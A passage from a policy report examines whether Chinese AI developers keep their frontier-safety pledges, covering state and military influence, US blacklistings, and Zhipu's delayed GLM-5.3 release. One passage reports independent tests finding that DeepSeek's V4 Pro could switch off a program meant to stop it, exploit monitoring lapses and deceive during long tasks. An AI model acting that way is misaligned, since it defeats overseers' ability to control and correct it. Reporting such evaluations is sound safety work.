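The government also wants AI adopted widely and quickly. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 promotes AI in science, industry, public services and daily life, and sets adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Jamestown Foundation (2025) found that Chinese policy treats control of advanced AI and its rapid spread as mutually reinforcing. That may be true of content filters and reliable software, which make customers more willing to buy, but it is less obviously true of a severe-risk test that delays a model by three months. An official who must meet an adoption target has a reason to want that test finished quickly, even if nobody in Beijing wants a dangerous model.

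When Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026, the party-owned newspaper Global Times dismissed the idea as a "Cold War" tactic. The newspaper was responding to an American competitor's proposal at a time when China was behind in the AI race. A Chinese company that withheld a single model would be doing something much smaller than what Anthropic proposed. But the Seoul commitments also cover development, and a Chinese company that announced a halt to all work on more capable models would be adopting the position Global Times attacked.

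### Tang Jie's memo

Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, disagreed with the idea of restricting open models while officials were still considering it. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) describes an internal memo by Tang that Bloomberg reported on 12 July, four days after news of the commerce ministry's meetings. Tang argued that frontier AI should remain broadly accessible, and that security comes from wide participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers. Zhipu had taken part in the ministry's meetings, so Tang probably knew what the officials had in mind.

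Zhipu suffered no visible punishment. It released its GLM-5.3 model on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The October proposal then made open release easy. This is some evidence that a Chinese founder can argue against a policy before the government adopts it.

Tang's memo does not show that Zhipu could have defied a government decision. He wrote it for his own staff, and his position had plenty of official support. Jamestown Foundation lists benefits that the state gets from open Chinese models, including a larger market for Chinese AI chips and the spread of Chinese technical standards in developing countries. Openness also helped Zhipu's business. Stronger evidence of independence would be a founder publicly opposing a restriction after it came into force, or refusing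 a security agency's request for a model.

In this disagreement, officials were considering restrictions while Tang, the founder of Zhipu, argued for openness. Sceptics imagine the opposite, a reckless state forcing a cautious company to release something dangerous. Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments, and Tang's view is hard to reconcile with its promise to withhold a model whose risks it can't control, because broad participation does not help if a model is too dangerous to publish. Xiao Qian (2026), of Tsinghua University, nevertheless counts Tang and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng among the laboratory leaders who have recently stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment.

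State direction would make some pledges more reliable if Chinese officials came to fear open-weight models more than the companies did. Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a scholar of US–China technology policy, who thinks China may decide that open-weight models are too dangerous to release as they approach the abilities of Mythos.

### Which promises Beijing would enforce, ignore or override

Beijing is most likely to enforce promises that match what its regulators already demand. Companies that protect training data, secure their infrastructure and prepare for incidents keep the Chinese industry commitments and also serve the state's security aims. A promise to keep agents under human control also fits the CAC's guidelines. If the October proposal becomes final, the state will have the legal power to stop companies from giving some hacking technology to foreigners, regardless of the companies'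 own thresholds.

It would probably ignore most promises to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for severe risks or test whether models could help make biological weapons. No binding rule requires these steps, and Chinese companies that fell short of the Seoul commitments have faced no known penalty. The companies' own intentions matter most for these promises.

The state is most likely to override companies' promises about models that are very good at hacking. Officials fear foreign models like this, the founder of a security firm close to the government wants a Chinese one, and the export proposal would not stop Chinese agencies from using it. If Zhipu withheld such a model from the public, the state might well approve and still secretly ask for a copy.

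The sceptics' second premise is therefore too broad. We have little sign that Beijing wants its companies to release models that might escape human control or help terrorists make weapons, and good reason to think it does not. The premise is much more convincing when applied to the state getting private access to hacking models, although no public evidence shows that Beijing has yet demanded a model that a company had promised to withhold.

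## Military-civil fusion and AI developers

China's armed forces, like its security agencies, might want a powerful hacking model. The government's policy of military-civil fusion is intended to bring civilian technology to the armed forces. Under it, the civilian and military sectors are supposed to share technology, people and contracts. Sceptics often cite the policy as proof that Chinese developers work for the military whether or not they want to, and American officials have cited it when blacklisting companies that signed the safety pledges.

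### How the policy works

The idea of military-civil fusion predates Xi Jinping's rule. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, which would help the economy and make them more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the policy under its present name in 2007, and Xi made it a national strategy with a central commission to oversee it. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for the Georgetown research centre CSET, officials now use the term less in public but still have the same goals.

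The policy is meant to fix a weakness in military procurement. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, long bought most of its equipment from a few inefficient state-owned conglomerates and had little contact with the private companies developing the best new technology. Since 2015 it has advertised more of its contracts on public platforms, where private companies can bid. Companies and universities also run joint laboratories with defence groups, and officials try to align civilian and military technical standards. The PLA has held technology contests modelled on those of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

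Military-civil fusion also has dedicated investment funds. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Kania and Laskai, Center for a New American Security, 2021) counts more than 35 set up since 2015, with about US$68.5 billion in planned capital. It warns that some may have overstated how much they raised, or passed money back to the state-owned arms makers.

The drone maker Sichuan Tengden is an example of what the government hopes for from military-civil fusion. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in it. It later sold a combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapons system.

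Sceptics tend to treat three claims about AI developers as one: that the law makes every company serve the military, that many companies choose to do so for money, and that the military can use civilian models without the developer's help. Each claim has different evidence and would have different implications for a safety pledge.

### Whether companies have to serve the military

In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, said that Chinese companies must share technology with the military "under penalty of law". Kania and Laskai found no law requiring this. The investor Peter Thiel had cited an amendment to China's constitution, but they traced his claim to a 2017 change to the Communist Party's own constitution, which merely lists military-civil fusion among the party's strategies. China's legislature had been considering a dedicated law since 2012 but had not passed one when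 they wrote. Chinese experts complained that the lack of a legal basis was holding the policy back.

Some broader laws impose duties on companies. The National Defence Law of 1997 penalises anyone who refuses to perform "national defense obligations", and the National Security Law of 2015 requires companies to safeguard national security. Kania and Laskai considered these provisions too vague to support a system of compulsory technology transfer. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 is more concrete, but it lets the state requisition civilian equipment and facilities only after ordering a mobilisation in an emergency. A company's pledge would therefore offer the least protection in a war or a crisis over Taiwan, when the military would most want what the company had withheld.

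Kania and Laskai write that if the military badly wanted a particular technology, it could get it through pressure outside the law. But they argue that coercion works poorly as a routine method, because a modern weapons system needs thousands of willing suppliers. They also describe companies resisting civilian agencies. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi hesitated, then delivered it as paper printouts. Tencent and Alibaba initially refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring programme.

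These examples are useful because companies seldom resist the state publicly. But they are old, and the companies were protecting commercially valuable data, not a safety promise. Kania and Laskai expected party committees and funding with political conditions to make orders harder to evade.

### Companies that sell to the military by choice

Chinese experts cited by Kania and Laskai estimated that only 2 percent of private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, mostly in supporting roles, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. Civilian customers often paid better, and the military's licensing and secrecy requirements were burdensome. Companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong, could not get the necessary licences. If officials still apply that rule strictly, it would exclude several of the best-known AI developers, although officials could make exceptions for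 companies they valued. The security firm 360, which signed the Chinese industry commitments, left the New York Stock Exchange and relisted in China, apparently to show its loyalty.

The large technology companies still had some military connections. Baidu had a joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned defence conglomerate, that reportedly worked on AI for military command and control. Baidu and iFlytek helped organise a machine-reading contest for a PLA department that wanted to use the technique in military intelligence. Alibaba's cloud business had apparently supported data centres for military-civil fusion projects. Kania and Laskai thought such companies had reason to limit this work or keep it quiet, since visible military ties could damage their business abroad.

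McFaul and colleagues provide newer and more systematic evidence. They used keyword searches and a language model to find 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA had awarded between January 2023 and December 2024, and checked a sample by hand. The notices named 1,560 winners. They then examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts and sorted them by self-reported ownership, using "nontraditional vendor" for a company that reports no state owner.

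| Type of supplier | Organisations with at least two contracts | Total value, where disclosed | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors made up more than 70 percent of these suppliers and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But state-owned companies received about 63 percent of the disclosed money, and CETC alone won 90 contracts. The study therefore supports the conclusion that the PLA has found many new suppliers, but the old ones still get most of the money. It is also consistent with the 2 percent estimate, because a few hundred suppliers are a tiny fraction of China's high-tech companies.

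The study covers only public notices, so it misses classified purchases, which probably include the most sensitive ones. Some vendors may have hidden state owners. The definition of an AI-related contract is broad enough to include drones, virtual reality and simulation software. The disclosed contract values totaled only $535.5 million over two years, against a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether military-civil fusion had caused the growth in private suppliers or whether these companies would have sought the contracts anyway.

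Most of the private suppliers that the study describes in detail specialize in drones, satellite data or combat simulation and do not develop frontier models. However, the most successful of them, iFlytek Digital, has close ties to iFlytek, which signed the Chinese industry commitments. iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, including one for a speech-processing and translation system. iFlytek sold its shares in the firm in 2021, but the buyers were ultimately iFlytek executives. Tsinghua University, a founding member of the association that represents China in international AI safety discussions, won seven contracts. One was for software that generates virtual targets to test AI on drones.

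These suppliers competed for the work. The notices list nearly 3,800 organisations as bidders. A company that wins a public contract may later gain subsidies, a better reputation and more profitable contracts awarded without open competition. This looks much more like a market than conscription, although a company might also bid to please officials.

Researchers still disagree about how well the policy works. The abstract of *China's Military-Civil Fusion and Military Procurement* (Asia Policy, 2021) suggests that the policy's record may be further evidence that China struggles to bring market forces into its state-owned sector. Kania was also sceptical in 2021, but told a US congressional commission in 2023 that the policy was consequential and might have particular impact in newer fields such as AI (*The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*). The two positions are consistent,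 since a policy can fail to reform the arms industry and still succeed in a field where established companies have less of an advantage. The contract data lend some support to this, but they do not show how good the products were.

### Use without the developer's help

The PLA can use a model with open weights without a contract with its developer. It can download the model, run it on a closed network and train it further on military data, and the developer may never know. This also applies to foreign models. In 2024 researchers at Chinese institutions, some of them belonging to the PLA, described a military question-answering tool they had built on Meta's Llama model, although Meta's terms prohibited military use.

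Military use of a Chinese open-weight model is therefore not evidence that its developer cooperated, or that the state directed it. Kania and Laskai similarly pointed out that Chinese military users could adopt the AI platforms that Baidu, Alibaba and others had opened to the public, just as they could adopt American ones.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that CSET researchers studied thousands of the PLA's procurement requests and found it experimenting with AI for drone swarms, deepfakes, cyber defence and ship tracking. A general-purpose model could help with some of these tasks, but a procurement request does not show whose model the system will use.

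### Zhipu and the Entity List

The US government has made official findings about several Chinese developers. American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. A committee of officials from the commerce, state, defence and energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds names by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote.

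The committee added Zhipu and nine related companies in January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. The rule in the Federal Register (2025) gives the reason in one sentence: the companies advance China's "military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. To list a company, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted or may act against US interests. The rule published none of those facts and named no contract, military customer or project. For an optics company listed in the same rule, it did specify the technology, lithography for making advanced chips.

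Zhipu replied that the decision "lacks factual basis" and would not materially affect its business, according to the statement reproduced in Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*. It also promised to keep to "the highest safety standards". But it did not mention the military in the statement, and so neither confirmed nor denied having worked for the PLA.

The listing is some evidence of military ties, because several departments took part in the decision and may have seen classified information. Outsiders cannot judge how strong any such information was. Even if the finding is correct, it does not establish that the state forced Zhipu to do anything, since a company can help modernise an army because it is paid to.

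### Alibaba, Baidu and the Pentagon's list

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies" under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. The definition extends well beyond arms makers. According to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), it covers companies owned or controlled by, or affiliated with, specified Chinese military, security or other government bodies, as well as contributors to military-civil fusion. A company must also operate in the United States, directly or indirectly.

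On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies. Tencent had been on the list since 2025 and called its inclusion "a mistake". The Pentagon has been barred from contracting with listed companies since 30 June 2026, and from June 2027 the ban will extend to many indirect purchases of their products. *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes the update as a warning shot at Beijing and Wall Street.

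The Pentagon justified listing both companies by saying they were indirectly affiliated with the commission that manages China's state-owned companies and contributed to military-civil fusion through their ties to the industry ministry, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Blacklist Hits China AI Giants Alibaba, Baidu, and Unitree*. The law does not require the Pentagon to present public evidence, as The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* points out.

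Alibaba and Baidu both rejected the Pentagon's list of military-related firms in statements to Global Times (*Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms*, 2026). Alibaba said it was neither a military company nor "part of any military-civil fusion strategy", and Baidu called the suggestion "entirely baseless". Alibaba then sued. According to Tang's Associated Press report, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026), the company said in its petition that it had no relationship with the state-assets commission and held no military licence. It also said that it dealt with the industry ministry because every company in China has to, including American ones, and argued that "a regulator is not an affiliate".

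Alibaba has a good point about the industry ministry. If regulation by the ministry were enough, almost any Chinese AI developer could count as a military company, and the label would give no information about what a particular developer did. The Pentagon may have stronger evidence that it has not published. Baidu's reported laboratory with CETC is a much more direct link to the military than the ministry's oversight. But Alibaba's and Baidu's blanket denials are hard to reconcile with earlier reports about their military connections, unless those connections were minor or have ended.

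American courts have so far given the Pentagon considerable latitude over the list, and a judge ruled against the drone maker DJI in 2025. Alibaba won a narrow victory in October 2026. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California ordered the government to stop enforcing a rule that kept the Pentagon from doing business with companies that lobby for Alibaba. The order did not settle whether Alibaba helps the Chinese military.

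### The listing of DeepSeek that Washington withheld

A US interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites unnamed Reuters sources who said the Trump administration then held back the listings to avoid increasing tension with Beijing. A senior State Department official had told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. The Commerce Department published no rule listing DeepSeek, and therefore no official grounds or evidence for listing it.

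If the sources are right, diplomacy influenced who appeared on the list. It may also have influenced the Pentagon's list. The Straits Times' *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China’s military* (2026) reports that in February the Pentagon posted a version naming Alibaba and Baidu, then withdrew it minutes later. That version had dropped CXMT and another chipmaker, YMTC, which the June list restored a few weeks after President Trump met Xi in Beijing. The Pentagon did not explain the withdrawal, so diplomacy's role in it is a guess.

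The allegations could still be true. Officials may delay a well-founded listing for diplomatic reasons, and they may also publish a weak one. A company's absence from these lists therefore does not clear it, and the date of its listing is poor evidence of when its conduct changed. Restraint by one department also does not necessarily prevent another from acting, as when the Department of Homeland Security later ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products.

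### Military customers and promised tests

The Seoul commitments do not mention military use, and the Chinese industry commitments do not restrict military customers. A signatory that tests a model as promised and then sells it to the PLA has therefore broken neither pledge, though there may be other good reasons to object to the sale. American signatories also sell to their own armed forces. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, competed for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

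A safety pledge would be weaker if a military customer could have a model exempted from the promised tests. For example, a PLA institute might pay a developer to adapt a model for finding flaws in foreign software and to install it on a closed network. The developer would have tested the public version, but the adapted one could be far more dangerous. The Chinese industry commitments require the developer to red-team a model before releasing or updating it, but the developer could argue that a private delivery is not a release. The Seoul text leaves less room for this argument. It requires companies to assess a model's risks before deployment, taking the deployment setting into account, and its promise to withhold a model covers development as well as deployment.

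The Seoul text would still let a company treat the military differently if it did so openly. Companies set their own thresholds, so a company could state in its safety framework that a hacking model is too dangerous for the public but acceptable for military use. Readers could then judge that policy. A secret exemption would violate the pledge, but military secrecy would make it very hard to detect.

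An army might test an AI system more thoroughly than a civilian customer would, because it needs the system to recognise targets correctly and obey its operators. Its interests conflict with the pledge when the dangerous ability is the one it wants to buy. A test showing that a model is unusually good at breaking into networks would give a military customer a reason to buy it, even though the same result would give a civilian developer a reason to stop.

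If military-civil fusion works mainly through contracts and subsidies, as Kania and Laskai argue, a developer that skipped a test to satisfy the PLA would more often be choosing to break its promise than obeying an order. In the earlier formula, military business would lower *w*, the chance that a company keeps its pledge when left alone, more than it raised *d*, the chance that the state forces a breach. Companies anywhere can face that temptation, and military customers outside China also press developers to relax their limits, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

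A developer could clarify its position by stating in its safety framework whether the same tests and thresholds apply to models it supplies to the armed forces. A secret contract might still contradict the statement, but the company would then have to lie about its military work, whereas now it can say nothing.

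## How Chinese companies have kept their pledges

A company can break a safety pledge by not doing the promised work, even without pressure from a ministry or an army. Until mid-2026, the Chinese signatories had published very little evidence of that work. Several then changed their practice within a few months, as did Moonshot AI, which had signed neither pledge.

### Safety frameworks

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, had pledged to produce a safety framework by February 2025. Later that year, AI Frontiers judged that none of the three had fulfilled the commitments and described compliance in the rest of the world as "patchy".

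Zhipu described its position more favourably. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, asked Zhipu and two American signatories, xAI and OpenAI, the same questions.

| Question | Zhipu | xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the status of your safety framework? | Published, implementation in progress | Published, implementation in progress | Published, implementation in progress |
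| Does a written policy require you to tell outside authorities when a model exceeds your threshold for unacceptable risk? | Yes, a regulator only | No | No |
| Before release, did you test versions fine-tuned for dangerous tasks? | Yes, in three or more areas | No | No |
| Do you have a plan for keeping human-level AI under control? | Yes, unpublished | No, working on it | Yes, unpublished |

These are the companies' own answers, and Zhipu did not say which document it meant. Zhipu and AI Frontiers could both be right if Zhipu published a document without the thresholds that the Seoul text requires.

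The position was not much clearer by late 2026. When Zhipu launched its GLM-5.3 model that August, the company said the model needed extra safety tests because of its hacking skills. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports high scores on hacking benchmarks but gives no threshold that the model had approached or crossed. A company with a working framework would have had such a threshold to report. There is even less evidence about MiniMax and 01.AI. MiniMax's licence for its M3 model prohibits some uses, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, but a list of forbidden uses is not a safety framework. It is therefore doubtful that any of the three companies has met the Seoul terms.

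Political obstacles are unlikely to explain why a Chinese company has not written a safety framework. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks that companies could copy, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers notes that the laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI safety institute.

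Zhipu said in the survey that it had a written policy of promptly telling a regulator if tests showed that a model exceeded its threshold, even if it never released the model. It did not choose the option that added a public statement. If the policy works as Zhipu described it, officials would learn about a dangerous model and the public might not. This could help the government prevent an accident, but it could also allow officials to secretly demand a model they would otherwise not have known about.

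Zhipu also said it had fine-tuned its models for dangerous tasks in areas including biology, chemistry and hacking, to see how harmful they could become. This is a sensible test for a company that publishes its weights, because anyone who downloads them can do the same. OpenAI said it had instead tested versions without refusals, which it considered appropriate because it keeps its weights private. Zhipu's answer is reassuring if it is true, but outsiders would need to see the results to check it.

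### Published test results

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, looked for such results. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises Reuters' account of the study, gives these findings:

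- 31 releases (3.6 percent) had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model.
- Nine of those (1.1 percent of all releases) had the result available at or before launch.
- 813 releases had no safety disclosure at all.

The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure but no result the researchers could match to the model. In 22 of the 31 matched cases, the result appeared only after people could use the model.

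The count is in some respects a harsh measure of how well the companies have kept their pledges. It starts more than three years before any of them had signed one, so a company could have improved a lot after signing without much effect on the total. It also includes Moonshot and StepFun, which signed neither pledge. The percentage gives every release equal weight. If the companies published results mainly for their strongest models, the share of those models with results would be higher than 3.6 percent.

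The Chinese pledge also does not explicitly require a test result for each model. The companies promised to disclose their safety measures and tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks. A signatory might claim to have done this with a general statement on its website, but that would not much help someone decide whether to trust a particular model. Fuller disclosure is possible, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) showed in its summary of companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. Its entry for Anthropic lists individual biology tests and the outside firms that supplied them, and describes human baselines and the thresholds for ruling a danger in or out. The entry cites 12 pages of a system card (a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards).

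SemiAnalysis measured only disclosure, so the companies may have tested models privately. They must have done some testing, because the Cyberspace Administration requires a security assessment before a chatbot reaches the Chinese public. CAICT, a state research academy, also runs safety assessments that companies can register for, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company could go through several rounds of tests and still count among SemiAnalysis's 813 blanks. However, the mandatory tests mostly concern political and other forbidden content, so they are little evidence that anyone checked for severe risks.

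Other organisations published some of what the companies did not. According to Concordia AI, a state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. In the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI's own monitoring found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. The dangers that the pledges address were therefore growing while most companies published nothing about them.

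### The change in late 2026

Tencent launched its Hy4 model on 4 November 2026. In its announcement, Tencent (2026) promised to release the model's weights and system cards within days and said its approach to responsible release focused on cybersecurity and biological safety. The system card ran to 81 pages. Thorbecke says Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. Tencent had signed only the Chinese industry commitments, which don't require outside evaluation, so the card went beyond its pledge.

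Chang (2026) reported in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to reduce the risk of misuse. This precaution suits an open-weight model because a filter on Tencent's servers has no effect once people run the model on their own computers. Someone who wanted the missing skills could still train the model further, but that takes data and expertise.

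DeepSeek commissioned outsiders to examine whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. In late October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported a Chinese AI safety group's findings on the company's latest model, probably from the same assessment. The model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, but it could still switch off a program meant to stop it, exploit lapses in monitoring, and follow instructions to deceive during long tasks. Because these findings are unwelcome publicity for DeepSeek, they are better evidence of a real test than a clean result would have been.

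Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, according to Thorbecke. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reported that Moonshot first offered the model only through its API and promised the full weights by 4 November. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed. ByteDance set up a new safety department, Concordia AI reported in October.

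Alibaba's decision to keep its best model closed looks most like withholding a risky model, but its motive is unclear. Alibaba never promised to withhold a model, and because it sells cloud services, keeping the model closed protects its business whether or not the model is dangerous. An announcement that the model had failed a safety test would have shown that safety was the reason, but Thorbecke reports no such announcement.

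Moonshot had signed neither pledge, but it took steps similar to the signatories' at about the same time. Something other than a signature must have prompted it, and the same cause may well explain much of what the signatories did. Possible causes include more capable models, pressure from officials, concern about foreign regulation, and embarrassment over the SemiAnalysis count, which Reuters had reported on 9 October.

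Companies also responded to complaints about promises unrelated to severe risks. Signatories of the Chinese pledge agreed to protect users' data. In September Zhipu apologised after a dispute over how its coding tool ZCode handled data, and made fixes. TechNode's *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS* (2026) reported that the company then published the tool's source code. Zhipu also planned to let customers ask it not to retain their data, except for some services and for information it keeps for legal, security or abuse-prevention reasons. Customers can notice mishandled data and switch to another company, but they would have much more trouble noticing that a company hadn't tested for biological weapons risks.

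### Zhipu's delay of the GLM-5.3 weights

Zhipu's handling of GLM-5.3 is the closest to a public test of its Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model. On 14 August 2026 the company announced that it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

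The model card gives some support to that reason. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities in software, and ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether it can write working attacks.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, percent of 1,507 tasks | 84.5 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench, average score over 41 tasks | 54.4 | 24.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
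| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 within six hours | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was slightly better than the American models at finding flaws and clearly worse at exploiting them. But its score was more than double its predecessor's on ExploitBench and more than triple on ExploitGym. Zhipu wrote in the model card that GLM-5.3's cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected".

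This was only partly an accident, because Zhipu had deliberately trained the model in controlled environments to find vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that Zhipu wanted a model that was better at finding flaws and got one that was also much better at exploiting them. Because the Seoul commitments also cover development, a company that took them seriously would have decided before such training how much hacking skill was too much.

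It is hard to say how dangerous GLM-5.3 was. In July the American and British AI safety institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. The most severe outcome is for a model to run code of its own choosing on the target, and Kimi K3 did not do this in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable proprietary models, with their safeguards off, did it in 20 tasks on average. GLM-5.3's average score falls between those of Kimi K3 and the proprietary models, but it is not possible to tell from an average how often it reached the most severe outcome.

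During the two weeks, Zhipu gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and it trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once they had the weights. The delay still gave defenders a head start. By Zhipu's count, its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

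Zhipu released the weights on the evening of 28 August, exactly two weeks after the launch. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, quotes the company as saying that it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber capabilities. The model card describes the conditions of the hacking benchmarks down to the number of output tokens, but it doesn't report what the safety evaluation found, whether any partner advised against release, or what Zhipu changed as a result.

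Zhipu also released GLM-5.3 under a new licence. It had published GLM-5.2 and earlier models under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with them. The new licence still allows people to run and fine-tune the model and sell products based on it. But according to Interconnects, a company that sells access to AI models and takes in more than US$10 billion in any 12 months, including its affiliates' revenue, must pass a security review by Zhipu before any commercial use of the model. Zhipu decides the scope and method of that review.

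### A company decision, a state request or a commercial motive

The delay began about five weeks after the last of the commerce ministry's reported meetings with Zhipu and other developers. According to CNAS (2026), the options discussed at those meetings went as far as barring public release. Zhipu may have acted out of concern about the model, at an official's request, or for business reasons. These explanations lead to somewhat different predictions.

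| | Concern about the model | Request from officials | Commercial motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the weights come out | When the tests give a satisfactory result, however long that takes | When officials agree | After a short, planned period in which only Zhipu can sell access |
| Whom the restrictions affect | Anyone likely to misuse the model | Foreigners, or everyone until a review is over | Rivals that could sell the model themselves |
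| What the company publishes | The findings of its tests | Little about its reasons | Impressive scores |

The release of GLM-5.3 is strong evidence against one version of the state explanation, that officials asked Zhipu to keep the model from foreigners. Officials were worried in July about overseas access to Chinese models, yet Zhipu let foreign programmers download the weights as easily as Chinese ones. The security review in the licence depends on a company's revenue, not its nationality, and Zhipu carries it out. If officials had asked Zhipu to restrict foreign access, the company ignored them without visible punishment, which seems unlikely.

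A request for a security review is much harder to rule out. The Jamestown Foundation concluded on 13 August, the day before the launch, that Beijing was moving towards a tiered system in which frontier models would face a security review. Two weeks of tests followed by a worldwide release would fit such a review, and Zhipu might well have preferred to present one as its own idea. No public evidence shows that officials requested or conducted one.

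Several facts suggest a commercial motive. Zhipu announced the length of the delay in advance, which suggests that it expected the model to pass. It sold access through subscriptions and its own API from the start, when nobody else could host the model. The licence places its strictest condition on large cloud companies, which have lawyers and security teams and are among the users least likely to use the model for crime. Criminals would ignore the licence. Warning that a model is almost too good at hacking is also good publicity for the company that makes it.

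During the delay, Zhipu also released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence. If Flash was similarly capable at hacking, the delay made little sense as a precaution. But Zhipu may have matched its precautions to each model's risk, as a company concerned about safety should, if Flash was much weaker. Separate hacking scores for Flash would help to settle this.

But commercial motives don't explain everything. A company that wanted only a sales advantage had no need to recruit security partners or set up a site for disclosing flaws. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, has written about safety at some length, and Inferential Gap, a newsletter, finds that his thinking draws heavily on American AI leaders, including their warnings and delayed releases. Tang had argued in July for keeping frontier AI open. A short delay followed by full release is roughly what one would expect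 from someone who believes in openness but has begun to worry about its risks.

Zhipu most likely chose the delay itself, out of some real concern, and made sure that it lost little by waiting. The company knew that officials were considering restrictions and may have seen a voluntary delay as a good way to prevent them. In that case, the state influenced the decision without directing it. This conclusion is tentative because it depends partly on Zhipu's own account and on the absence of any report of a government review.

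None of this shows that Zhipu kept its promise to withhold a model whose risks it cannot control. It postponed a release and then went ahead on schedule. Zhipu has not published a risk threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether GLM-5.3 was safely below one or whether one existed. Moonshot's promise to publish the K3.1 Pro weights by a fixed date raises the same doubt, because committing to a release date before testing is finished makes it more awkward to act on a bad result. It would be much better evidence if a Chinese developer missed its own deadline and explained which test had caused the delay. According to Willison, Zhipu launched GLM-5.4 in late November, which gave it another opportunity to provide such evidence.

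### The silence before 2026

Chinese state institutions have disclosed more about severe risks than private companies have. CAICT pressed the signatories of the Chinese pledge for disclosures and got only generic ones, while the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a state-affiliated think tank published their own test results. This suggests that the state did not order companies to keep quiet about these risks. If it had, official bodies should have kept quiet as well, and companies that spoke up should have got into trouble, but neither happened.

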